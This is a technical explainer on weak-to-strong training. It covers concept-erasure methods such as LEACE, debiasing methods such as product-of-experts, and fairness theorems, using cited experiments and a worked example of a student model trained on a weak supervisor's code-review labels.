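LEACE rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, removes the part that correlates with the label, and then reverses the rescaling. Of all the linear edits that hide the label from linear classifiers, this one changes the representation least. For a label with two values, such as E, it removes a single direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) explains in an appendix that this kind of erasure is closely related to the difference between the average representations of the two groups. Concept scrubbing extends the technique to whole networks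 by erasing the concept at every layer in turn. In the example, that would include the layers where the student still needs D to choose a rule.

Older methods can do more damage. They train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the unwanted concept, and then remove whatever the probe uses. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can rely on features of the main task even when the concept's own features predict the concept perfectly. The probe in their proof maximizes its margin, the distance between its boundary and the nearest examples. If task features line up with the concept on those examples, using them widens the margin. Removing the direction the probe uses then mixes task features with concept features or removes the task features outright. Repeating the removal many times can erase everything in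 the representation.

A probe for supervisor errors is more likely to pick up features of the careful rule because D predicts E only weakly. Any such feature that is more active on hard programs, such as the number of steps traced, will improve the probe's predictions. Removing the probe's direction would then damage the careful rule along with D.

A linear penalty doesn't prevent imitation, though. After the penalty erases D, the student's representation still contains S, and the student can still give the supervisor's answer every time. A later layer can also compute E from Y and S, since a neural network isn't limited to linear operations.

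Some layers may already contain the exclusive-or of two features as a separate direction. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a forum discussion, describes experiments in which linear classifiers could read the exclusive-or of two unrelated features from Llama 2 13B, an open language model. One of the features was whether a statement contained the word "not". The finding may not hold for other models, since a participant who tried something similar on another model got above 90% accuracy on each feature but at most 75% on their exclusive-or. A classifier can reach 75% without representing the exclusive-or by answering yes whenever either feature is present, which is right in three of the four combinations.

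If the supervisor's errors did have their own direction, a linear penalty would remove it but could still leave Y and S in place, while a stronger adversary would remove at least one of them. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) extends the theorem about averages from linear classifiers to polynomials, which can also multiply the numbers in a representation together. A polynomial of degree N can do no better than a constant if the groups have the same average for every product of up to N of these numbers.

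With the +1 and −1 coding, the product of Y and S is +1 when the supervisor is right and −1 when it is wrong, so an adversary of degree 2 can predict every error. To hide E from this adversary, the representation must give up some of its information about Y or S, and the training loss favors keeping S. Strengthening the adversary to make the penalty more thorough therefore moves the representation from losing only D towards losing the truth as well.

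### Errors that fall more often on one class

So far the supervisor has missed bugs as often as it has raised false alarms. Suppose instead that, of its 155 errors, 120 are buggy programs it passed and 35 are correct programs it rejected, and that there are still 500 programs of each kind. Now 77% of the programs the supervisor got wrong are buggy, against 45% of those it got right. A student's truthful answer therefore predicts E even without S, because a program the student calls buggy is more likely to be one the supervisor got wrong.

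Researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether a classifier can treat two groups of people alike when the outcome it predicts is more common in one of them. The weak-to-strong case has the same structure, with the inputs the supervisor got right as one group and those it got wrong as the other. The base-rate gap is the difference between the two groups' shares of buggy programs, about 32 percentage points.

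*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that a classifier whose answers don't reveal the group must make errors when there is such a gap. Consequently, as *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) states, the error rate in at least one group is at least half the gap. In the example, the student must misclassify at least 16% of the programs in one of the two groups, even if it could otherwise classify every program correctly.

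The student has to call the same share of programs buggy in both groups, and it loses the least accuracy by making its errors in the smaller group. It would have to pass about 50 of the 120 buggy programs that the supervisor passed. Its overall accuracy would fall by only 5 points, but it would repeat the supervisor's error on all 50 programs.

A stricter penalty would also require that the student's features reveal nothing about the group among buggy programs alone or correct programs alone. Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that if one group's programs are buggy more often than the other's (a base-rate gap), features that meet both this requirement and the original one carry no information about whether a program is buggy. The difference between the two groups' features has three parts: a difference among buggy programs, a difference among correct programs, and the base-rate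 gap multiplied by the difference between buggy and correct programs. The two requirements make the total and the first two parts zero, so the third part must be zero too. Since the gap isn't zero, the features can't distinguish buggy programs from correct ones.

The theorem also has a version for penalties that succeed only partly. Suppose a student flags 90% of buggy programs and 10% of correct ones, a difference of 80 points, and the share of programs that are buggy differs by 32 points between the two groups. The product of these differences is about 26 points. The student's answers must differ between the groups by at least that much in total, adding the difference in the overall rate of "buggy" answers to the larger of the differences among buggy programs and among correct ones. If both groups have the same share of buggy programs, as in the original example, the theorem sets no limit.

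*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* also discusses a different requirement, that the classifier have the same error rate in both groups. A student that is always right meets this requirement whatever the gap, because its error rate is zero in both groups.

### When suppression costs nothing

A penalty can be harmless for some supervisor errors, but only if part of the input determines the true answer and reveals nothing about where the supervisor errs. A student that sees only this part can't imitate the supervisor's mistakes. Its lowest possible loss on the weak labels is the full 0.62 bits, which it reaches by favouring the true answer on every input.

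Random labelling errors meet the condition without any penalty, because nothing in the input predicts them. If a rater's only fault is preferring longer replies, its errors can also meet the condition once the developer hides the replies' lengths, provided the remaining content still shows which reply is correct.

Errors on hard inputs usually fail the condition. In the example, whether a program is correct depends on the code that the careful rule traces. That code also shows how many steps the trace takes, and so whether the program is hard. Any part of the program that settles the answer on the hard cases therefore also shows that they are hard.

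The loss can still be small in special cases. If the careful rule were right on 96% of easy programs instead of 90%, it would be the better rule at both levels, so the student wouldn't need D to choose between the rules and would lose no accuracy if D were erased. An adversary with access to S could still use the careful rule's answers to predict errors, though. Penalising only what predicts errors among inputs of equal difficulty would let the student keep D, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because Y and S would still determine E within each level.

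## What accuracy did debiasing methods lose, and on which inputs?

Debiasing researchers have measured how much accuracy models lose when training discourages them from using a cue. Unlike in the weak-to-strong setting, their labels are mostly correct and they usually know the cue in advance. Their results still show how large the loss is in real models and which inputs it affects. Some methods reduce the influence of training examples that a model can solve using the cue alone. Others remove the cue from the model's input or internal representation.

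### Product-of-experts and learned-mixin

Much of this work uses natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. In MNLI, a large dataset for the task, the premise usually implies the hypothesis when the two share many words. A model can therefore do well by counting shared words, but it may then conclude that "the judge thanked the lawyer" implies "the lawyer thanked the judge".

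Product-of-experts is a method for discouraging this. The developer first trains a bias-only model, a small classifier that sees only the cue, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. For each input, it gives a probability b to every possible answer. The developer then trains the main model, whose own probabilities are p, through a combined prediction:

p′ = softmax(log p + log b)

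Adding the logarithms and applying the softmax multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer and rescales the products to sum to 1. Training compares p′ with the correct label but adjusts only the main model. At test time, the main model answers alone.

With cross-entropy loss, each example pushes up the main model's score for the correct answer with a gradient of size 1 minus the probability that the prediction gives that answer. Suppose the main model starts by giving each of three answers a probability of one third. Under plain training, the gradient's size is 0.67. When the bias-only model is added, the combined prediction at this starting point is the same as the bias-only model's, so the size is 0.2 if that model gives the correct answer 80% and 0.9 if it gives 10%.

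The effect grows during training. Once the main model also assigns 80% probability to the correct answer and 10% to each of the others, the combined prediction reaches 97%. The push toward the correct answer is then 0.03, compared with 0.2 under plain training. The main model therefore learns little from examples that can be solved using the cue, and most from examples where the cue is misleading.

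Learned-mixin is a variant that adds a gate g(x), a number that the main model learns to compute for each input x:

p′ = softmax(log p + g(x) · log b)

When the gate is 0 for an input, the bias-only model has no influence on training for that input. A gate of 0 on every input would amount to plain training, so the loss includes a term that penalizes low confidence in the gated bias-only prediction.

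*Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes what product-of-experts would produce with ideal training. The main model's probability for each answer is proportional to the answer's true probability given the whole input, divided by b, the bias-only model's probability for that answer. If the cue and the rest of the input are independent given the label, and the classes are balanced, the result is the answer's probability given only the rest of the input.

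The division can also produce errors. Suppose a question has two answers, the whole input makes the first 70% likely, and the bias-only model gives it 80%. The ratios are 0.7/0.8 ≈ 0.88 and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, so the main model prefers the second answer even though it is less likely. Xiong and colleagues prove that, for two balanced classes, the ideal main model fails to choose the more likely answer exactly when the bias-only model gives that answer a higher probability than the whole input does.

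### Losses on three language tasks

In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) tested both methods on BERT, a language model from 2018. They trained it on MNLI, on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, and on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. They measured accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data, and on test sets where the cue is unreliable. One of these, HANS, consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words, whether or not the premise implies the hypothesis. Another, PAWS, consists of question pairs that share most of their words, whether or not they are duplicates.

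The table shows accuracy in per cent. Most figures are averages of five training runs.

| Training data and cue | Test data | Plain training | Product-of-experts | Learned-mixin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, shared words | Ordinary | 84.6 | 83.0 | little change |
| | HANS | 61.1 | 69.2 | 64.9 |
| MNLI, hypothesis alone | Ordinary | 84.6 | 82.8 | 79.5 |
| | Hard subset | 76.8 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| FEVER, claim alone | Ordinary | 85.8 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
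| | Symmetric | 57.9 | 61.7 | 60.4 |
| QQP, shared words | Ordinary, duplicates | 88.4 | 80.8 | 77.5 |
| | Ordinary, non-duplicates | 92.5 | 93.5 | 91.9 |
| | PAWS, duplicates | 96.9 | 71.0 | 69.7 |
| | PAWS, non-duplicates | 9.8 | 49.9 | 51.7 |

In the "hypothesis alone" and "claim alone" rows, the bias-only model received only one of the two sentences, because certain words in it help predict the label. The hard subset of MNLI contains the examples that such a model gets wrong.

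Both methods improved accuracy on most of the special test sets and reduced it on most of the ordinary ones. The losses varied widely. On MNLI, learned-mixin lost almost no accuracy when the cue was shared words, but it lost 5.1 points when the cue was the hypothesis alone.

The QQP results come closest to an exchange of accuracy on one class for accuracy on another. After plain training, BERT called nearly every PAWS pair a duplicate, so it was right on 97% of the duplicates and 10% of the non-duplicates. Debiasing raised accuracy on the non-duplicates to about 50%, but the model then missed almost a third of the duplicates, and it also missed more duplicates in the ordinary data.

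### The loss fell on inputs that the cue could solve

Utama and colleagues found that a product-of-experts model trained not to rely on words shared between the premise and hypothesis lost accuracy on MNLI mostly on examples that the bias-only model could solve. These examples contributed so little to training that the method in effect shrank the dataset. Adding the bias-only model back at test time restored accuracy on ordinary data to the level of plain training, but accuracy on HANS also fell back to its original poor level.

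The makeup of the datasets fits this explanation. The shared-words model answered 53% of QQP's training examples correctly with more than 80% confidence, compared with 12% of MNLI's. Product-of-experts therefore weakened the training signal on over half of QQP, and it lost more accuracy there than on MNLI.

So debiasing lowered accuracy on easy inputs, if "easy" means solvable by the cue, and raised it by 3 points on the hard subset of MNLI. The worry about weak-to-strong training is the reverse, that a penalty would lower accuracy on hard inputs. The difference comes from the labels. MNLI examples on which the cue misleads usually still have correct labels, so giving them more influence teaches the model the task, whereas a weak supervisor's labels are often wrong on the inputs it struggles with.

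Part of the loss came from bias-only models that were too confident. Xiong and colleagues repeated the experiment with shared words and found that product-of-experts reduced ordinary accuracy on MNLI from 84.2% to 82.8%. They then adjusted the bias-only model's probabilities to match how often its answers were right, and retrained the main model. Ordinary accuracy recovered to 84.1%, and accuracy on HANS rose from 68.1% to 70.7%.

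When the cue was the hypothesis alone, the bias-only model had been underconfident, and the same correction lowered ordinary accuracy slightly, from 83.2% to 82.7%. This agrees with the theorem about departures from the best answer. Utama and colleagues' own method, confidence regularisation, lost no ordinary accuracy on MNLI but lost some on QQP.

### The supervisor as the bias-only model

Product-of-experts needs a bias-only model, and in the weak-to-strong setting nobody knows which cue to give it. Some debiasing researchers deal with unknown cues by using a generally weak model. In one experiment, Xiong and colleagues used a bias-only model with the same architecture as the main model but trained it on only part of MNLI. The gain on HANS was about the same as with the shared-words model, but ordinary accuracy fell by 3.5 points instead of 1.4. A general model can solve many more examples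 than the shared-words model can, so product-of-experts reduces the influence of more of the training data.

A weak supervisor is also a general model, and it produced the training labels. If the labels are the supervisor's own probabilities, using the supervisor as the bias-only model removes the training signal. When the student starts at 50% on each of two answers, the combined prediction equals the supervisor's prediction b, which is also the label. The gradient is therefore zero on every input, and the student learns nothing.

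If the labels are the supervisor's most likely answers instead of its probabilities, some signal remains, but it is poor. In the example of the 1,000 programs, say the supervisor is 95% confident on each of the 700 easy programs and 60% confident on each of the 300 hard ones, matching its accuracy. If the student starts at 50%, plain training pushes it towards the supervisor's label with a strength of 0.5 on every program. Under product-of-experts, the push is 0.05 on easy programs and 0.40 on hard ones.

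| | Plain training | Product-of-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Total push | 500 | 155 |
| Share from hard programs | 30% | 77% |
| Share from wrong labels | 15.5% | 32% |
| Push from correct labels minus push from wrong labels | 345 | 55.5 |

The training signal from each program equals the chance that its label is wrong, so most of the signal comes from hard programs, and the share from wrong labels doubles. The net signal towards the truth falls to 16% of what it was.

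Ideal training gives no better result, because the student still imitates the supervisor. The supervisor's label is always its most likely answer, so that label has probability 1 given the input, and dividing by b can't make the other answer more likely.

A developer might instead give the bias-only model only the difficulty of each program. In the example, half the programs at each difficulty level are buggy and the supervisor labels half of them buggy, so the bias-only model would predict 50% for every program and have no effect on training. Product-of-experts acts on cues that predict the label, but difficulty predicts only whether the label is wrong.

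### Removing a cue from the input

Removing a cue altogether can also reduce accuracy, even when the remaining features fully determine the answer. Khani and Liang (2020) prove this in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* for linear regression with more features than training examples, where many weightings of the features fit the data perfectly. The training method they study picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

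In one of their examples, the target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the real features, and the cue is s = z₁ + αz₂ for some number α. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, which gives s = 1 and y = 2, so the data don't show the effect of z₂.

- A model without the cue puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂. The sum of squares is 4.
- A model with the cue puts a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s. The sum of squares is 2, so training prefers this solution.

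Substituting the definition of s into the second model shows that it predicts 2z₁ + αz₂. The correct weight on z₂ is 2, so using the cue helps when α is between 0 and 4, and the model is exactly right when α = 2. Outside that range, using the cue does harm. Whether removing the cue helps therefore depends on how it relates to features that the training data do not cover, which a developer can't determine from the cue and the labels alone.

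This qualifies the earlier result that a penalty is harmless if part of the input determines the true answer and reveals nothing about the supervisor's errors. That result concerned the best possible solution, but with limited data, even a cue that adds no information can make the right solution easier to find.

The researchers found similar losses in real data. In one experiment, they trained a small neural network on 1,000 photographs from the CelebA dataset to predict whether a celebrity is wearing lipstick. The network with the cue also received a label for whether the person is wearing earrings. The last column gives results for a network without the cue that had additional training, described below.

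| Group | Share of photographs | With cue | Without cue | Without cue, self-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Without the cue, average accuracy falls by only one point, but accuracy falls by 11 points for people wearing both and rises by 26 for people wearing only earrings. The average hides most of this change, as PGR can. As in the language tasks, accuracy is lost on inputs where the cue points to the right answer.

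On a dataset of pairs of handwritten digits, the accuracy gap between networks with and without the cue shrank as Khani and Liang added training examples. Weak labels are easy to produce, so more data might reduce this part of the accuracy loss in weak-to-strong training. It would not help where the penalty has erased information the student needs.

Measured accuracy can also fall because the test labels are biased. When Khani and Liang removed 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "black", from comments that a classifier had to sort into toxic and non-toxic, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. But the labellers had marked some comments as toxic merely for saying that a user is gay, so part of the fall came from the classifier agreeing less with their prejudice. Similarly, a student that stops copying its supervisor will score worse on weak labels, and only gold labels can show whether it has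 become less accurate.

Self-training recovered much of the loss on photographs. The network that saw the cue labelled 50,000 unlabelled photographs, and a second network learned from these labels and the original 1,000 without seeing the cue. Khani and Liang prove that, in the linear case with enough unlabelled data, the second model makes the same predictions as the first. This would be a drawback for a weak-to-strong student, because the first model would pass on any errors it had copied from the supervisor's labels. The results on photographs are more encouraging, because the self-trained network kept most of the gains on the two groups where the cue misleads.

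Removing one cue can increase reliance on another. When the researchers removed hair colour from a network that had both hair colour and earrings as extra inputs, accuracy on people wearing only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

### Erasing a concept from the representation

A language model picks up most cues from the text itself, so a developer can't withhold them. Kumar and colleagues' theorem about probes suggests that erasing such a cue from the representation will damage features of the main task. They tested this on three real datasets using RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, and on a synthetic dataset where a sentence's representation was the sum of pre-trained vectors for its words. In each dataset, they varied how often the cue went together with the task label, from 50% of examples (no correlation) upwards.

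The researchers started with a classifier that did not use the concept, so removing the concept should not have affected it. One dataset was a version of MNLI in which the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". They trained a probe for the concept, removed the direction it used, and repeated this many times. Whenever the concept correlated with the label, the classifier ended up guessing at random. On two datasets of tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%. On the synthetic task, accuracy fell faster when the correlation was stronger.

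Stopping concept removal when accuracy first drops can leave a classifier more dependent on the concept than it was before. In the synthetic task, with the concept and the label matching on 80% of examples, accuracy first fell at the seventh removal step. The original classifier had ignored the concept, but by that step changing the concept in the text shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, because the removal had mixed the concept's features with the task's.

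They also tested adversarial training, which uses the same kind of penalty as the one on I(Z; E) described earlier. It reduced the model's reliance on negation words in MNLI but did not eliminate it, and it brought no significant reduction on the other three datasets. When they applied it to an MNLI classifier that had not been using negation words, the classifier began to use them.

The adversary's accuracy was a poor measure of success. It stopped falling at about the level of the correlation between concept and label, because the main task's features alone could predict the concept that well. A developer who penalises predictors of supervisor errors would face the same ambiguity, since an adversary that still does better than chance might be using a trace of the supervisor's label or a feature that the student needs.

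The loss of accuracy depends partly on the method. *LEACE* removes as little as possible, and it lost much less accuracy on a similar task, predicting people's professions from BERT's representations of their short biographies. Erasing gender from the representations lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%, and it narrowed the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1% but the gap widened to 0.158, so the classifier had recovered part of the bias from the information that remained.

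Performance fell far more when the model needed the erased concept. The same researchers used concept scrubbing to remove linear information about parts of speech (noun, verb, etc.) from every layer of several language models. As a control, they also erased a random subspace of the same size. The table shows the prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
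|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Parts of speech erased with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| Parts of speech erased with an older method (SAL) | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| Predicting from word frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

After the erasure, Pythia 12B did worse than a predictor that uses only the frequency of each token. The random control shows that not every erasure of this size does this. The older method did much more damage while erasing the same concept, so a large loss alone is not evidence that the model needed the concept.

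Erasing the features that predict a supervisor's errors would probably reduce accuracy more than erasing gender and less than erasing parts of speech. Length and flattery, like gender, matter little to the right answer. The number of steps in a program's trace is more like a part of speech, because the student computes it while finding the answer. No experiment described here erased predictors of a supervisor's errors, so the loss on hard inputs remains unmeasured.

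### Which inputs lose when the concept goes with the answer

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) work out which inputs lose accuracy when a concept is more common in one class than in the other. Their main example is a set of 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to hide is whether the patient has a chest tube, a treatment for collapsed lungs. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 88% show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the images without one, a base-rate gap of 77 percentage points.

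LEACE gives images with a tube and images without one the same average representation, so any linear score for collapsed lung must also have the same average in both groups. An accurate score would have a higher average in the group with a tube, because most of those patients have a collapsed lung and most of the others do not. To make the averages equal, erasure has to lower the scores of patients with a tube relative to everyone else's, or make the score worse at separating sick from healthy patients in one of the groups.

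Erasure lowers accuracy on the patients who follow the usual pattern, meaning sick patients with a tube and healthy patients without one. He et al. measure accuracy as the probability that a linear score ranks a random patient with a collapsed lung above a random patient without one. Suppose this probability is 0.90 both among patients with a tube and among patients without one. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread and erasure leaves the ranking within each group unchanged, their formula gives 0.62 when the sick patient has a tube and the healthy one does not. These are 39% of all pairs of a sick and a healthy patient. When only the healthy patient has a tube, the probability rises to 0.99, but these are less than 1% of all pairs.

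The measured results fit the theory. Across 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, the predicted loss tracked the observed loss. In the X-rays, the chest tube was still detectable after erasure among patients with the same diagnosis, although a test on all patients together suggested that erasure had worked. SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label, doesn't avoid this conflict.

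By the same formula, debiasing could lose accuracy on hard inputs in the weak-to-strong setting, where the concept to erase is the supervisor's error, E. In the earlier example with unequal errors, 77% of the programs the supervisor mislabelled were buggy, against 45% of those it labelled correctly. The programs that follow this pattern are the bugs the supervisor missed and the correct programs it passed. Suppose the student ranks a buggy program above a correct one 90% of the time, both among the programs the supervisor mislabelled and among those it labelled correctly. Linear erasure of E lowers this to 81% when a missed bug is compared with a correct program that the supervisor passed, and raises it to 96% when a caught bug is compared with a correct program that it rejected. In the language and photograph experiments, the losses were on inputs where the cue pointed to the right answer.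 When the cue is the supervisor's error, the losses fall on the missed bugs, where the student most needs to improve on its supervisor.

To fix this, He et al. erase the concept separately within each task class. On the X-rays, this recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the chest tube was about as hard to detect as it was after LEACE.

In the weak-to-strong setting, the classes are the true answers. Among truly buggy programs, the supervisor errs exactly when it labels a program correct, so erasing E within each class is the same as erasing the information in the supervisor's label beyond the true answer. In the original example, where errors are symmetric, ordinary LEACE erases difficulty but leaves the supervisor's label. The class-by-class version erases both and keeps the careful rule's answer, so the student scores 90% on both easy and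 hard programs. This method needs no more gold labels than a penalty on E does, because finding the errors already requires the true answers.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and He and colleagues applied the method to fixed representations. If a student kept training on weak labels after the erasure, it would still be rewarded for reconstructing the supervisor's label. *LEACE* leaves open whether training would get around such a constraint by encoding the concept nonlinearly.

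## What do weak-to-strong experiments show when the pattern of errors changes?

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can produce very different students if they make their mistakes on different inputs. Burns and colleagues tested this in 2023 by flipping as many gold labels in each dataset as the real weak supervisor had got wrong. All the label sets for a dataset then had the same number of errors, so any difference between the students came from where the errors fell.

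### Same accuracy, different errors

The researchers compared the real supervisor's labels with five artificial error patterns. The ceiling model in the table is the copy of the student that they trained on gold labels.

| Pattern | Inputs with wrong labels | What predicts the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | Those the small model gets wrong | Whatever misleads the small model |
| Random | A random selection | Nothing |
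| Longest prompts | Those with the most characters | Length |
| Shortest prompts | Those with the fewest characters | Length |
| Ceiling model unsure | Those on which the ceiling model is least confident | Difficulty for the student |
| Ceiling model confidently right | Those it gets right with the most confidence | Ease for the student |

PGR varied widely across error patterns. Students did well with random errors, and their accuracy often kept improving throughout training. With the real supervisor's labels, they often improved at first and then began to learn the errors. They learned the errors much faster when these fell on the longest prompts. To fit those labels, a student has to answer shorter prompts correctly and longer ones incorrectly, which is easy for a model that already knows the answer and can tell how long the prompt is.

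The pattern that places errors where the ceiling model is unsure comes closest to a supervisor that errs on hard inputs. Burns and colleagues plot its results for individual datasets, but they give no average and don't compare it with the other patterns in their discussion. The pattern also differs from a real supervisor's errors. The ceiling model would get many of these inputs wrong, so a student has little accuracy to gain on them. And the labels are wrong on every input below a confidence threshold and right on every input above it, whereas real models get some hard inputs right. In the mathematics experiments described earlier, for instance, GPT-5.4 solved 11 of the 33 problems in the hardest band.

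In the unsure pattern, the supervisor errs on exactly the hard inputs, so penalizing every feature that predicts its errors would also penalize every feature that reveals difficulty. In the prompt-length patterns, the same penalty would target length, which the student usually doesn't need.

### Errors that the student can reproduce exactly

Burns and colleagues also built a case in which the student could copy its supervisor perfectly. They ran science questions from the SciQ dataset through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family, which turned each question into a list of numbers. The supervisor was a linear classifier that used only the first part of the list, and the student was a linear classifier that used all of it. The student could match the supervisor exactly by giving zero weight to the rest of the list. They trained each supervisor on 10,000 questions with gold labels and used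 it to label the remaining 13,000.

The students improved little on their supervisors. They agreed with the supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right, which means the students had learned many of the errors. Agreement still fell short of 100%, probably because the training data were limited and training lightly penalized large weights.

The researchers then replaced the supervisor's labels with gold labels, randomly flipped to give the same error rate. The students were far more accurate than the labels they had trained on. In a third version, the researchers added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that saw the first 300 numbers. The student averaged out the random errors but kept the supervisor's own, so its accuracy came close to what the supervisor had scored without the added flips.

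Adding random noise to the weak labels seems a poor defence against imitation. When Burns and colleagues tried this with language models, the students reproduced the weak labels less well, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate.

In the SciQ experiment, the student had information that its supervisor lacked, and some of it could have helped on questions the supervisor missed. Training on the supervisor's labels did not reward using that information, because a student could fit the labels without it.

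### The weak label in the prompt

In another test, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's answer to every prompt ("I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect") and asked for the student's answer. The student could therefore imitate the supervisor by repeating a word.

| Training | Average PGR, original prompts | Average PGR, weak label in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
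| With the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

Plain fine-tuning recovered almost nothing. The confidence loss, which rewards a student for being sure of its own answers, still produced gains on several tasks, but its average gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

The supervisor's accuracy and the student's knowledge were the same with both kinds of prompt. Only the ease of predicting the supervisor's answers changed, so most of the gain on the original prompts must have depended on the student's difficulty predicting them. The test is extreme because a real student has to work out its supervisor's answers, but a model that could do so nearly perfectly from the input alone would probably give a similar result.

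An error penalty would not help here. The analysis of the penalty showed that a student can satisfy it completely by representing only the supervisor's label, and in this test the label is the easiest thing in the prompt to represent.

### Neighbours that the supervisor labels correctly

A student can beat its supervisor only if something stops it from copying the supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* sorts earlier theories by the advantage they assume the student has. Some assume it has more capacity than its supervisor, others that it is trained with stronger or better-suited regularisation (such as a penalty on large weights), and others that its training stops early.

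*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) makes precise the earlier point that a student can't easily copy a mistake without also erring on similar inputs that the supervisor got right. Two inputs are neighbours if, for example, their representations are close or one text is a fluent paraphrase of the other. If a student answers neighbours alike, copying one error makes it contradict the correct labels nearby and so fit the weak labels less well.

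The copying is costly only if mislabelled inputs have enough correctly labelled neighbours. Lang and colleagues call this property expansion. It holds with factor c if, for any sufficiently large set U of mislabelled inputs,

P(neighbours of U | correctly labelled) > c · P(U | mislabelled)

If U makes up half of the mislabelled inputs, its neighbours must make up more than a fraction c/2 of the correctly labelled ones.

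In the earlier example of 1,000 programs, the supervisor catches 90 of the 150 hard programs with bugs and misses 60. If c is 1 and a student copies the supervisor on 30 of the 60 missed bugs, the neighbours of those 30 include more than half of the 90 caught bugs. If the student answers neighbours alike, it matches 30 wrong labels but contradicts more than 45 correct ones, so it would fit the weak labels better by reporting every bug.

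For hard programs, copying stops being worthwhile once c exceeds 60/90, about 0.67. For easy programs, where the supervisor misses 5% of bugs, the threshold is 5/95, about 0.05. Errors on hard inputs are easier to copy because fewer similar inputs have correct labels.

The student's representation determines which programs are neighbours. The supervisor in the example catches bugs that show familiar signs. If the representation groups programs by those signs, the neighbours of a missed bug are mostly other missed bugs, and the student can easily copy the errors. If it groups programs by what the code does, missed and caught bugs are neighbours, which makes the errors harder to copy. An error penalty that erased the features behind the careful rule would therefore remove both information the student needs for the answer and the similarity that makes errors hard to copy.

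Lang and colleagues give an example in which the student's performance depends on its representation. A simple rule labels a review positive if it contains the word "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and leaves all other reviews unlabelled. A student that only counts words can put all its weight on those two words, in which case it reproduces the rule exactly and can only guess on the other reviews. A linear classifier trained on representations from SentenceBERT, a model that encodes the meaning of sentences, did better than the rule on the reviews the rule labelled and reasonably well on the rest.

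Lang and colleagues' theory only needs the student to give most inputs the same answer as most of their neighbours. They also show that expansion can be estimated from a finite sample, and they found signs of it in real data, though they describe their experiments as limited in scope.

### Misfit and the features a student can represent

The gain also has a simple formula in some settings. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study tasks where the answer is a number and errors are average squared differences. They call the difference between the trained student's answers and the supervisor's labels the misfit, and prove that

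student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 5 and the student still differs from the weak labels by 2 after training, the student's error is at most 3.

The proof is geometric. Training picks the function closest to the supervisor from all the functions the student could learn. If the truth is also one of these functions, and the average of any two of them is another, then the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the squared distance from the student to the supervisor plus the squared distance from the student to the truth.

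The set of functions the student can learn is convex, as the result requires, if developers train only the student's last linear layer, but usually not if they train the whole network. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of the result for limited data and for students that can only approximate the truth, with extra terms that shrink as the data and the student improve. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the student's gain over its supervisor closely matched the misfit between them.

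Making the weak labels harder to fit is not guaranteed to help, though the formula might suggest otherwise. An error penalty makes them harder to fit, but it may also remove features that the true answer depends on. If it does, the student can no longer learn the true function, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Li and Cai cover this case for a linear student trained to the best possible fit:

student's error = part of the truth it cannot represent + part of the supervisor's error it can represent

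In their earlier example, one student had an error of 6, while its supervisor had an error of 5. Charikar and colleagues' theorem rules this out for a student that can represent the true function exactly.

The formula also shows when erasing a feature helps. Suppose the feature is uncorrelated with the others and scaled so that its average square is 1. Let a be its weight in a correct answer and b its weight in the supervisor's answers. A student with the feature learns the weight b, which adds (b − a)² to its error. A student without it misses the feature's contribution to the correct answer, which adds a². Erasing the feature therefore helps when (b − a)² is greater than a².

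| The supervisor's use of the feature | Error with the feature | Error without it | Effect of erasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature is irrelevant but the supervisor uses it (a = 0) | b² | 0 | Helps |
| Wrong sign (b = −a) | 4a² | a² | Helps |
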